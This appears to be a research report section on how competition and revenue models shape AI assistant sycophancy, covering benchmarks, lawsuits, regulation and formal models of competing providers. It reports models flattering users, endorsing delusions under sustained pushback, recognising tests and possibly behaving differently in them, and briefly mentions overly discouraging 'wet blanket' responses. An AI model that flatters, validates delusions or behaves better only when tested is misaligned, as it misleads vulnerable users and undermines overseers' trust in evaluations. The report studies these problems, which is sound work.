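OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* explains that free users can turn off ads in exchange for fewer daily messages. This supports the computing term in the formula. If free conversation were profitable by itself, OpenAI would have no reason to limit it for people who don't see ads.

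Anthropic has chosen not to put advertisements in Claude. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that even advertisements kept apart from the answers would give the company a reason to maximise the time people spend with Claude and how often they return. It also argues that advertising incentives tend to expand once a product has them, and that the most useful conversation may be a short one.

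The argument about incentives is sound, but part of it also applies to subscriptions. Anthropic sells flat-fee plans, and a customer who returns often is more likely to renew. Forgoing ads also costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, which has more than a billion users who pay nothing. Anthropic can afford to turn down advertisers because businesses provide most of its income.

### Customers who pay for correct answers

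Anthropic expects usage fees to remain the "substantial majority" of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by the amount of text Claude processes, with subscriptions such as Pro and Max as a separate stream. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

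OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Friar told investors in August that it now earned more from companies than from consumers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*). Google and Meta are in a different position because their large advertising businesses let them run a free assistant at a loss for a long time.

Business buyers have more to lose from an assistant that agrees with mistakes. Suppose an engineer is convinced that a slow database is delaying her company's website, when the real cause is one very large image. A sycophantic assistant agrees and helps her spend four hours rewriting database code. Her time costs her employer $300 at $75 an hour, and the website is no faster. The assistant's maker earns $10 in usage fees instead of the $1 it would have earned from a candid answer.

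The maker comes out $9 ahead that day. If the employer spends $100,000 a year and leaves, the maker loses as much as it would gain from about 11,000 such afternoons. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers spending at least that much by the end of September. Business buyers can also switch quickly. Forlini cites a report that software engineers were using OpenAI's models more after a series of price cuts.

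This discipline works only if the employer notices the mistake. Anyone can measure whether a website got faster, but nobody can easily check a strategy memo that tells a manager his plan is excellent. The manager may also be the person who chooses the assistant. Employees can bring a chatbot they enjoy at home into the office, and Anthropic has described individuals to investors as a route to their employers. Business revenue therefore favours candour most in work whose results people can test, such as programming and accounting.

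It also doesn't automatically protect people who use free assistants. A provider can sell companies a terse, careful model and give consumers a chattier one. By contrast, OpenAI's October update to GPT-6 Luna reduced flattery only for people on the free and cheapest plans.

There are two reasons to expect the consumer business to stay important to OpenAI. Some investors think it could be more profitable than selling to companies. Jonathan Tower of the venture firm Catapult told Forlini that OpenAI's strong consumer brand could lead to higher margins. OpenAI also needs the money, since it lost $10.9 billion from operations on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

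### From weekly users to revenue

On 3 December 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff that revenue would replace weekly users as the company's most important measure. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* that Brockman called weekly users a proxy that needs "a second step to turn into revenue". OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, and its revenue had stalled nearly 20% below target.

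Brockman said, for example, that if the same spending would attract more weekly users in one region but more future revenue in another, staff should favour the second, as quoted in Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026). This rule gives less weight to visits that bring in no money than the Code Orange memo did a year earlier. The memo set a goal for daily users, which any extra visit could help to meet.

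That weakens the reason to please people who will never pay or see an advertisement. It strengthens the reason to please those who might subscribe, and OpenAI intends to push both subscriptions and advertising. The overall effect on the incentive to flatter depends on why people pay. The memo directs effort away from ChatGPT's manner if they upgrade for better programming tools, but toward it if they upgrade to keep talking to a personality they like.

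Brockman also told staff to plan over six months, not two years, because two years is "an eternity in AI". A short horizon favours flattery, because a warmer model can raise subscriptions within weeks, while a lawsuit over the same model may take years. If OpenAI discounted future money at 30% a year, for example, a $10 million settlement three years away would count as only $4.6 million today. However, Brockman was describing how to choose projects, and he told staff to resist commercial pressures that get in the way of the company's mission. He also promised to "thread safety and security through everything we do".

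### Lawsuits

Families have tried to increase providers' legal liability for harm to users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer and Google in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a chatbot character, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. The judge let Garcia treat the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to rule that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, so no jury decided her claims.

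In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence and cut short its safety testing in 2024 to launch the model a day before a Google event. The allegation about testing ties competition to harm more directly than OpenAI's own accounts do, but it is one side's claim. In November 2025 OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

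The same month, lawyers filed seven more cases against OpenAI in California, four of them over deaths. The plaintiffs blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy and its imitation of human empathy, among other features. The cases could settle whether a company is liable for how agreeable its assistant is, separately from any particular dangerous answer. Plaintiffs must still show that the agreeableness caused the harm, which can be difficult because people in crisis often have several serious problems at once.

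Lawsuits probably cost little directly per hour of use. If 1.2 billion people each used ChatGPT for an hour a week, that would be about 62 billion hours a year. Eight lawsuits at a hypothetical $10 million each would cost $80 million, or about a tenth of a cent an hour. Even a hundred suits a year would cost about 1.6 cents an hour, close to the one cent in the table. Damage to a company's reputation could cost far more, especially shortly before it sells shares.

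Legal risk is concentrated in a few conversations, so averages are misleading. A company can cut most of its legal cost by detecting users who are suicidal, delusional or children and treating their conversations differently. It then has little legal reason to be more candid with everyone else. For example, a shopkeeper who loses her savings after an assistant calls her plan visionary is unlikely to sue, or to win if she does.

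Legal and political pressure has nonetheless changed products. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, giving up some of its most enthusiastic customers. Those customers could move to smaller companion apps. A company with few assets also has less to lose from a large damages award than Google does, so liability gives an advantage to rivals that are too small or too remote to be worth suing.

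### Which rules bind every rival

In the invented two-firm market from the start of the report, flattering raised each firm's profit by the value of 4.5 million users, whatever the other firm did. If a government fines firms for flattering, and the fine equals the profit from 5 million users, both firms do better by staying candid and neither loses customers to the other. If the fine applies only to firm A, A stays candid and loses the value of 5 million users, while B flatters and gains the value of 4.5 million. A rule that binds only one competitor can therefore make it lose business for being candid without much reducing the total amount of flattery.

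Governments had taken five main steps that bear on this by the second half of 2026:

| Measure | Whom it reaches | What it requires | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry, September 2025 | Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent and Character.AI's developer | Information about companion chatbots | The agency can enforce its demand for information |
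| State attorneys general's letter, December 2025 | 13 companies | Nothing by law; it requests audits and other safeguards | No penalty, but states can sue under existing laws |
| New York's companion law, November 2025 | All companion services offered in the state | Reminders that the companion is not human, and a protocol for suicidal users | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California's companion law, January 2026 | All companion services offered in the state | Similar duties, with extra protection for minors | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
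| China's rules on human-like services, July 2026 | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Limits on human-like interaction | Action by Chinese regulators |

The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its questions included how the companies make money from users' engagement and how they test for harm. The answers could fill many of the gaps in the public evidence, but the inquiry doesn't change what a company may build. It also left out smaller rivals such as Chai and Replika.

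US state and territorial attorneys general addressed the subject most directly. In December 2025, dozens of them wrote to AI developers and companion app makers about sycophantic and delusional outputs. An earlier letter from 44 attorneys general had concerned harm to children. The December letter went to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, as well as small firms such as Chai. It asked them to commit by mid-January 2026 to independent audits, tests before release, and notices to users who had received harmful answers. Because the requests were voluntary, a company that spent money on them could lose ground to one that didn't. The letter puts pressure on companies mainly through its implied threat to sue.

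New York's and California's laws bind every companion service that operates there, wherever its maker is based, but they don't prohibit flattery. New York requires services to remind users at the start of a conversation and every three hours that they are not talking to a person. Cheng and colleagues found that such a label did little to reduce flattery's effect on people's judgement. California requires services to give break reminders to users they know are minors. An earlier draft of its law would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals and other techniques for increasing engagement, but legislators removed that provision before passing the law.

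The penalties also burden some firms more than others. OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion is about $137 million a day, so a fine of $15,000 a day would be about 0.01% of its revenue. The same fine could put a companion app with three employees out of business. California's law could cost a large company more, because a service with 10,000 injured users would owe at least $10 million.

Both laws also define a companion in a way that makes it debatable whether general assistants are covered. California's law covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs across repeated conversations, and excludes those used only for purposes such as customer service. People use ChatGPT for help with spreadsheets and also to talk about their troubles. If a court treated ChatGPT as a companion and a similar product as a productivity tool, the law would apply to only one of the two competitors.

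China's approach targets engagement-seeking more directly. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 would have barred providers from making it a design goal to replace human contact or induce dependence. It would also have required them to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and to make services that offer emotional companionship easy to leave. The easy-exit requirement would cover the goodbye tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in popular apps. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026.

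The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so Chinese competitors there all face them, but they don't constrain what the same developers offer abroad. Talkie, made by the Chinese company MiniMax, competes for American users against apps that the rules don't cover either. A ban on aiming at dependence is also hard to enforce, because a company that picks the winner of an A/B test on retention may produce dependence without writing it down as a goal.

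None of the five measures limits how often an assistant may agree with users who are wrong. A regulator that wanted such a limit could require every large provider to take the same test on the same date, for instance one that measures the share of users' false claims an assistant endorses. The regulator would have to update the questions often, since developers would train on them. The test would also miss most of the praise and reassurance people receive about private matters, where there is no agreed right answer.

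### Whether companies will act unprompted

In November 2025, three former officials of US consumer agencies, two of them now fellows at Georgetown's technology policy institute, proposed 17 remedies for sycophancy (Georgetown Law, 2025). They proposed that companies separate decisions about revenue from decisions about safety, name an executive responsible for sycophancy, tie pay to safety as well as growth, submit to independent audits, and notify users who had received harmful answers. The most drastic remedy was to recall a chatbot whose maker can't stem dangerous sycophancy. Such steps may conflict with how a company makes money, so the officials thought companies were unlikely to adopt them unprompted.

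Some evidence supports the opposite view. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update before any regulator ordered it to, and later retired GPT-4o despite protests from users who liked it. OpenAI and Anthropic also have a stronger commercial reason to sell accurate assistants because their revenue from business customers has grown since Georgetown's list appeared.

Enrique Cortés-Rello, who directs AI Hub, also questions whether profit is the cause. He told Expansión, a Mexican business magazine, that there is no evidence that companies designed their models to keep people hooked. He thinks models learned to humour people from human writing, because humans like to please each other. This may well explain part of the behaviour, since Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in a model before reinforcement learning began. But Georgetown's argument doesn't depend on bad intentions, because a company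 whose model became flattering by accident still has to decide how much to spend on correcting it.

Companies are likely to adopt some of the 17 remedies voluntarily and leave out those that would reduce usage or revenue. Naming a responsible executive costs almost nothing. Testing for sycophancy before release is cheap and helps a company avoid another public embarrassment. A recall is expensive, as is giving up a version that users return to more often, and a company that does either alone risks helping its rivals.

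Lawsuits may discourage companies from testing for the effects of sycophancy and publishing the results. In August 2025 Georgetown Law asked whether companies had run A/B tests of sycophantic against non-sycophantic behaviour, and how the two affected retention and paid subscriptions. If a company ran such a test and found that flattery sold subscriptions, a plaintiff's lawyer could show the result to a jury. Not running the test is safer for the company, unless a regulator requires every provider to run it and publish the result.

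## Whether assistants have become more sycophantic as competition grew

If flattery reliably won customers from rivals, assistants should have become more sycophantic as competition grew. ChatGPT had few serious rivals in early 2023, and by mid-2026 it had less than half of the assistant app market. Conlon and Schwardmann, who ran the experiment on decisions about money, work and policy, also compared models released over those years. Every model favoured the user's side, but newer models did so barely more than older ones.

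### Sixty messages to 54 models

The economists wrote two versions of an opening message for each of the 30 decisions in their experiment, with the user leaning a different way in each. In a task about paid work, for example, one user leans towards taking on more counting jobs and the other towards fewer. The economists sent the 60 messages to 54 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral AI, Alibaba and xAI, and kept each model's first reply.

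Claude Sonnet 4 then read every reply and noted which arguments it raised, using a list of 201 that the economists had sorted by the choice they favoured. In the paid-work task, good hourly pay is an argument for more jobs and boredom is an argument for fewer. The score for a reply is:

supporting share = arguments for the user's leaning ÷ all arguments raised

Suppose a user leans towards more jobs, and the model mentions that the work pays well, is simple and is boring. Two of the three arguments support her, so the reply scores 67%. A model's overall score is its average across the 60 messages.

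Each message has two versions because some decisions have better arguments on one side. A model that always gave two arguments for more jobs and one for fewer would score 67% with one user and 33% with the other, for an average of 50%. To score above 50% overall, a model has to change its arguments to suit the user.

All 54 models scored above 50%. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, the two the economists used in their experiment, together averaged higher than 35 of them. No model was as one-sided as the version the economists had instructed to flatter. The few earliest models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, and the score has risen slowly since 2024. A trend of that size would turn up by chance about one time in seven even if nothing were changing (p = 0.136). At that pace, ordinary models would need 10.1 years to become as one-sided as the version instructed to flatter.

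The trend could still be real. A p-value of 0.136 means the estimated slope is about 1.5 standard errors above zero, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise about 2.3 times as fast as the estimate. At the fastest rate, models would reach the instructed version's level in a little over four years. The scan is therefore good evidence against a rapid rise in flattery but weak evidence against a slow one.

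### What the score leaves out

In 24.4% of cases Claude found no argument on either side, and the economists counted those replies as 50%. If a model's other replies averaged 66%, its overall score would be:

0.756 × 66 + 0.244 × 50 ≈ 62%

This rule moves every model towards neutral and shrinks the differences between them by about a quarter. It could also hide a trend, because if newer models more often answered with a question or a general remark, their scores would fall towards 50% even if their arguments had become more one-sided.

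Four research assistants checked Claude's judgements on 160 conversations from the experiment. They agreed with Claude 79% of the time on whether an argument had appeared, and with each other 73% of the time, so the count of arguments seems fairly dependable. Claude's ratings of tone seem less dependable. On scales from 1 to 9, where 5 is neutral, the research assistants gave the ordinary chatbot an average of 5.4 for flattery and 5.8 for agreement, while Claude gave it 6.3 and 7.5. By Claude's ratings, all 54 models flatter users and agree with them, again with no significant trend, but human readers might have judged some of those models neutral.

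*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found five approaches, none of which evaluated whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

The scan also compares models under conditions that few users experience. The economists reached the models through APIs, the interfaces that programmers use, and told them all to be friendly and reply in about two sentences. That makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the system prompts, personality settings and memory that a company can use to make its app more or less flattering. The economists collected one set of replies from ChatGPT itself, which resembled those of their ordinary chatbot. They could not test versions that companies had already withdrawn, such as the April 2025 update. Each model also counts equally, however many users it has.

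Finally, the scan covers only one reply. In the experiment with people, the ordinary chatbot's first reply was 23 percentage points more likely to include an argument if it suited the user. Over a whole conversation of about three minutes, the figure was 29 points. The difference between the two figures could be due to chance, but tests with much longer conversations have found larger changes.

### Longer conversations and pushback

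In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests. One copy of Claude played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 messages and 250 of 80 messages. A second copy scored the conversations, usually without being told which model was being tested. Every model except o3, an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning, had some problems with sycophancy.

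The worst cases involved simulated users with apparent delusions, and they were most common with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. The models generally began by doubting the belief and suggesting that the user seek help, but became encouraging after the user ignored the suggestion for a few turns. A test of only the first reply would have missed this change. Even o3 gave way when the simulated developer instructed it to emphasise empathy. In one conversation, it helped a simulated cancer patient document a supposed murder plot by an oncologist.

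These scores allow only rough comparisons between models, because Bowman and colleagues started from 250 scenarios that they call fairly arbitrary. They were also Anthropic staff who used Claude to judge Claude, although a judge biased toward Claude would be unlikely to put Claude Opus 4 among the worst. OpenAI (2025) published its half of the exchange the same day, which had no section on Claude's sycophancy. It said that GPT-5, launched after the tests, had improved substantially.

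The clearest evidence that sycophancy has risen comes from Rozado's *The Age of AI Flattery*, an informal experiment with 2,400 simulated conversations about travel, relationships, mental health and similar topics. A simulated user objected to the model's first answer, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the model's next reply contained hints of flattery. Between about 10% and more than 50% of these replies did, depending on the model. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 flattered users more often than the older GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. When the objections were absurd, such as claims about mind control by 5G, between 3% and 20% of replies still gave them some support.

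However, Rozado names only a few models from each period, and an assistant can praise an objection without giving in to it. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization*, SYCON Bench tests for giving in by recording how quickly a model changes its position under sustained pressure and how often it shifts.

Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100* (2026), a table on a website that collects benchmark results, lists a sycophancy rate of 34 for GPT-4o, 48 for GPT-4.1 and 53 for GPT-5.2. If these rates are accurate, OpenAI's models have become more sycophantic, which seems to conflict with the company's claims of improvement. If each rate comes from 100 test items, as the title suggests, the 19-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 is probably too large to be chance. But the table doesn't include the method used to calculate the rates, so the results need further checking.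 It also lists rates of 58 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 16 for Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released together. The gap between those two models is more than twice as large as the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

### Personal subjects

Few tests of flattery about people's private lives allow a comparison over time. The ELEPHANT benchmark measures social sycophancy, meaning excessive validation of the image users want to have of themselves. Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models within a few months in 2025, so their results can't show whether the behaviour was growing.

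Anthropic has published figures from real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Willison, who quoted them in May 2026, reports sycophantic behaviour in 38% of the conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, two subjects Anthropic called exceptions. A scan about taxes, investments and bags of coffee could miss even a large rise or fall in flattery on those subjects. Anthropic's figures are self-reported, and they don't show a trend without comparable figures from earlier years.

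### What companies report about newer models

*Anthropic sycophancy reduction metrics for Claude 4.5 model family* (2026), a second-hand summary of an Anthropic post, reports that the three Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. The percentages depend on which scenarios Anthropic chose, so they don't mean that users received 70–85% less flattery.

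Sycophancy seems to have kept declining in 2026. In the system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are overly discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. In July Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model yet on its automated audit. That rating covers many kinds of behaviour, so it is weaker evidence about sycophancy.

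Anthropic has also tried to make comparisons between companies depend less on its own judgement. For *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to its free tool for testing models, two models from different companies each played the user in 181 scenarios with every model under test. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then scored the conversations. Newer generations did better on most measures, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. But the written results don't discuss sycophancy separately, so they show only that the newer models generally behaved better.

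Models may have improved less than such tests suggest, because many can recognise a test and behave more cautiously in it. Sonnet 5 said much more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects of this on the model's behaviour. When the Petri researchers made their scenarios more realistic, the rate at which Claude models mentioned a test fell by a median of 47%, but most models misbehaved about as often as before. That is mildly reassuring, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

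### Whether the rankings agree

A small consumer test also compared the main rivals. Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Claude* gave each chatbot five prompts designed to invite flattery. Gemini 3 was the most agreeable every time, ChatGPT with GPT-5.1 was generally balanced, and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently pushed back. The results from the named tests compare as follows:

| Source | Independent of the model makers? | What it measured | Result |
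|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Yes | Arguments in the first reply | All 54 models favoured the user, with little trend since 2024 |
| Rozado | Yes | Praise after an objection | GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 flattered more than older models |
| Wizwand | Apparently, but the original study is unclear | Giving in under pressure | Gemini 3 Flash 68, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 53, GPT-4o 34 |
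| Tom's Guide | Yes | Agreement on five prompts | Gemini 3 highest, Claude Haiku 4.5 lowest |
| Bowman and colleagues | No, Anthropic | Flattery in long conversations | o3 did best |
| *Anthropic sycophancy reduction metrics for Claude 4.5 model family* | No, Anthropic | Sycophancy and encouragement of delusions | Claude 4.5 models 70–85% below Opus 4.1 |

The rankings only partly agree. Gemini 3 models ranked as the most sycophantic in both tests that compared them with rivals, but one test used five prompts and the other doesn't explain its method. OpenAI had both the best model in Anthropic's 2025 tests, o3, and one of the two worst on delusions, GPT-4.1. GPT-4o, which became notorious for flattery, has one of the lower rates of giving in to users. It may have praised them lavishly while keeping to its answers. A company's rank therefore depends on which of its models a researcher picks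 and which kind of sycophancy the test measures.

The rankings don't match the companies' success with users either. Gemini and Claude both gained share of web traffic to assistants between October 2025 and October 2026, although Tom's Guide had put them at opposite ends of its ranking. Many people choose Claude for programming and Gemini because it comes with their phone, so these two cases can't establish whether sycophancy affects growth. But Claude's growth does show that a provider can report large cuts in sycophancy and still gain users.

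### Why the trend might be flat

Sycophancy scores could stay flat even if competition were pushing them up, as long as something else pushed them down. Sycophancy could also rise without competition, because developers have been building larger models for years. *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred.

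Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that providers have already found the level of flattery that users like best. If so, early models should have moved towards that level and then stopped, and companies that overshot should have turned back. The scan fits the first prediction, since the earliest models were less sycophantic and scores then levelled off. OpenAI's withdrawal of its April 2025 update fits the second. But if users share a preferred level, rival models should also be similarly sycophantic, and Rozado's rates ranged from about 10% to over 50%. Anthropic's reported cuts are also hard to explain this way, unless users hardly notice differences around their preferred level.

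Public embarrassment and new tests may instead have held sycophancy down. If so, it should have risen until spring 2025, when OpenAI's update was publicly mocked, and then fallen at companies that began to measure it. Several results fit this pattern. GPT-4.1 and the Claude 4 models, all on sale by early summer 2025, did badly in tests by both Rozado and Anthropic, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported large improvements in the models that followed. Fitting one straight line to a rise and a fall could make the trend look flat, so the economists could check for this pattern by fitting separate lines to models from before and after April 2025. This explanation matches the dated results best, but the evidence for the fall comes almost entirely from the companies, and Wizwand's figure for GPT-5.2 is evidence against it.

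Sycophancy may also have grown in forms the tests miss. Scores on short, familiar tests would then stay level or improve while flattery increased in long conversations, on private matters or when an assistant remembers the user. The tests do have such gaps. Models that started out candid became less so under sustained pressure from Anthropic's simulated users. The experiments described earlier, which gave models a user's profile or trained them on simulated users' ratings, also produced behaviour that standard tests can miss.

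Newer models may also be easier to make sycophantic. When Conlon and Schwardmann added an instruction to flatter, GPT-4o still drew people's choices together by about 0.1 standard deviations, but GPT-5.2 did not. Tests of default behaviour can't detect this, though it matters when users can choose a warmer personality. But most of this evidence shows what the tests miss at one point in time, and gives little reason to think that the sycophancy they miss has grown. Anthropic's audits, which do use long conversations, indicate that it has declined in Claude.

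Users' approval may have less influence on sycophancy than the April 2025 episode suggests. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of open models, SmolLM3, OLMo and Tülu. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Across nine comparisons, the score at that point averaged 101% of the score after training on preferences and 100% of the final model's score. In the comparison where later training added most, the model had already reached 85% of its final score.

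The developers of these open models didn't have ChatGPT's constant supply of clicks and votes to train on. OpenAI did, and it partly blamed those clicks for the sycophancy of its April 2025 update. Commercial assistants may therefore develop differently from the open models. If they develop in the same way, competition for thumbs-up clicks would change them little, and a flat trend would need no further explanation.

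## Formal models and simulations of competing AI providers

Researchers can't isolate the effect of competition by testing real assistants, because many other things changed as the market grew. They can isolate it in a formal model or a simulation, where they decide what each provider wants and how users choose. One team proved that competition can make assistants serve their users even when every provider is biased. Another found that training models to win over an audience made them less honest.

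### How many users have to notice

The invented two-firm market described earlier simply assumed that users would switch to the flattering firm. Another invented model shows what could decide which way they switch. Suppose a provider turns up its assistant's flattery. If no user noticed the harm, the provider would gain *g* points of market share. If every user noticed, it would lose *l* points. When a share *n* of users notice:

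change in market share = (1 − *n*) × *g* − *n* × *l*

The provider gains if *n* is below *g* ÷ (*g* + *l*). With *g* = 2 and *l* = 6, the threshold is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%.

If only 10% of users notice, flattery brings the provider 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 6 = 1.2 points. Two rivals that start with half the market each then face these choices, where the figures are firm A's market share:

| | B stays candid | B flatters |
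|---|---|---|
| A stays candid | 50% | 48.8% |
| A flatters | 51.2% | 50% |

As in the earlier market, both companies flatter, and each keeps its 50% share of the market. If flattery leaves the average user the equivalent of $10 a year worse off, after counting the pleasure it gives, users have lost that much and neither company has gained anything. Users would be better off if both companies stopped, but a company that stopped alone would lose customers.

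If 40% of users notice flattery, a provider that flatters loses 1.2 points, and both rivals stay candid. The same competition can therefore protect or harm users, depending on how many notice.

The threshold also depends on how readily people leave. If only a third as many users leave, *l* falls from 6 to 2 and the threshold rises to 50%. Noshin and colleagues found that some ChatGPT users who felt manipulated stopped conversing with it but kept using it for practical tasks. A company that counts only subscribers would not record these users as lost.

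More people probably notice flattery when it is heavier. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates perfectly rational users talking to chatbots that tend to validate them. Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic quickly grew sceptical when it agreed too much, and they fell into delusions much less often than users who assumed it was impartial. But a chatbot that made errors still misled these users more if it was also sycophantic.

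This gives a provider a reason to flatter moderately. If heavier flattery doubled *g* to 4 but led 45% of users to notice, the provider would lose 0.5 points (0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 6), whereas the milder version gained 1.2. OpenAI's April 2025 update fits this pattern, since it did well in testing before public mockery drew attention to its flattery. But that is only one episode, and nobody has published figures for *g*, *l* or *n* for a real assistant.

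### When biased assistants correct each other

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that a user can get nearly ideal advice from several assistants even if no provider shares her interests. In their model, the user must choose an action without knowing some fact about the world. The assistants have more information than she does, and each provider has its own preferences about which action she takes. The providers first fix how their assistants will converse, much as a developer fixes a model's weights before release. The user then learns how each assistant behaves, consults them and acts. The researchers study the Nash equilibria of this game, meaning the outcomes in which no provider could do better by changing its own assistant while the others stay the same.

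Their example is a doctor who consults assistants made by drug companies. Each company wants the patient to do well but also wants to sell its own drug. In the following invented numbers, each company gets a bonus of 0.4 when the doctor prescribes its drug:

| Doctor prescribes | Value to the patient | Value to company X | Value to company Y | Average of X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
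| Drug Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Company X wants the doctor to prescribe drug X, though it is worse for the patient. But one company or the other always collects the bonus, so the average of the two companies' values is exactly 0.2 higher than the patient's value for both drugs. Ranking the drugs by this average therefore gives the same order as the doctor's ranking.

The researchers call this market alignment. It holds when some weighted average of the providers' values, shifted up or down by a constant, stays close to the user's own values for every action and every state of the world:

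| *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *c* − *u* | ≤ ε

Here *u* is the user's value, each *U* is a provider's value, the weights *w* are zero or more and add up to one, *c* is the constant, and ε is the largest remaining error. In the drug example, the weights are one half each, *c* is −0.2 and ε is zero. The user doesn't need to know the weights or average anything herself.

The main proof is short. Suppose the market has settled into an equilibrium.

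1. Any one company could switch to completely candid advice. The doctor would act on it in the same way whichever company gave it.
2. Since the market is in equilibrium, no company would gain from this switch. Each company's value under candid advice is therefore no higher than its value now.
3. The same must then be true of the weighted average of the companies' values.
4. That average tracks the doctor's value to within ε, so candid advice would improve her result by at most 2ε.

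The doctor must therefore already be doing almost as well as she would with a perfectly aligned assistant. If ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, she loses at most 0.1. Variety alone doesn't guarantee this, and the researchers show in an appendix that the result can fail if each provider designs its assistant without regard to its rivals.

The argument works for drug companies because their biases point in different directions, but flattery is harder to cancel out. Suppose the shopkeeper deciding whether to put her savings into a shop would get 0.3 from opening it and 0.5 from waiting. If every provider gets a bonus of 0.4 when she opens the shop, perhaps because encouraged customers renew their subscriptions, every provider values opening at 0.7 and waiting at 0.5. Averaging the providers' values doesn't change them, so ε can't be lower than 0.2. The theorem then guarantees her only 0.5 −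 2 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is less than the 0.3 she would get by wrongly opening the shop.

Collina and colleagues also consider providers that try to serve the user but make random errors, which would average out across enough models. By their formula, a market with ten possible actions and ten possible states of the world would need 415 independent models to have a 95% chance of reducing ε to 0.1. Fewer might often be enough, since the formula is conservative. But sycophantic errors may not be random. If models tend to side with the user, as the scan of 54 models described earlier suggests, adding more won't reduce the average error.

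### Guarantees for less careful users

The proof above assumes a user who consults every assistant and always picks the best action given what she has learned. Another version covers a user who makes mistakes. She reports her beliefs honestly during each conversation, then picks each action with probability proportional to *e*^(λ × expected value), so she picks better actions more often. The higher λ is, the more careful she is. With λ = 10 and two actions worth 0.5 and 0.3, she picks the better one 88% of the time. Her mistakes reduce her expected value by at most the natural logarithm of the number of actions, divided by λ.

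This version also assumes that the user's information and the assistants' information overlap enough that having one reduces the need for the other, and it requires long conversations. By the paper's formulas, a user with two possible actions would need 60 trillion rounds to have a 90% chance of estimating the value of each action to within 0.1. Those formulas cover the worst case, and real conversations could converge far sooner, but the theorem doesn't establish much about a chat of eight messages.

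Another version is closer to how people use assistants. The user tries every assistant, finds the one that gives her the best average results on the questions she cares about, and then uses only that one. Market alignment alone then guarantees that her result is again within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned assistant would give her. The researchers compare this to an employer that signs a contract with one provider after an evaluation period.

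All of these versions assume that the user correctly interprets what the assistants tell her, which Collina and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The versions also assume that providers find the equilibrium of a very complicated game, and equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler settings.

### Whether the condition holds in data

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of models can come closer to a person's values than any single model. In one test, GPT-4.1-mini played an ordinary person and scored 1,000 moral scenarios. The same model then scored them again under 100 rewordings of its instructions, to imitate 100 imperfect attempts to capture that person's values. The best weighted mix of the 100 had about 52% less error than the best single one. In a similar test against real people's average film ratings, the error fell by 71–75%.

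A plain average of the models did badly, and on films it was worse than the best single model. A user who asked several chatbots and averaged their answers might therefore gain nothing. This doesn't undermine the theorem, which relies on competition between providers to produce good advice, but it means that variety helps only if the providers respond to each other.

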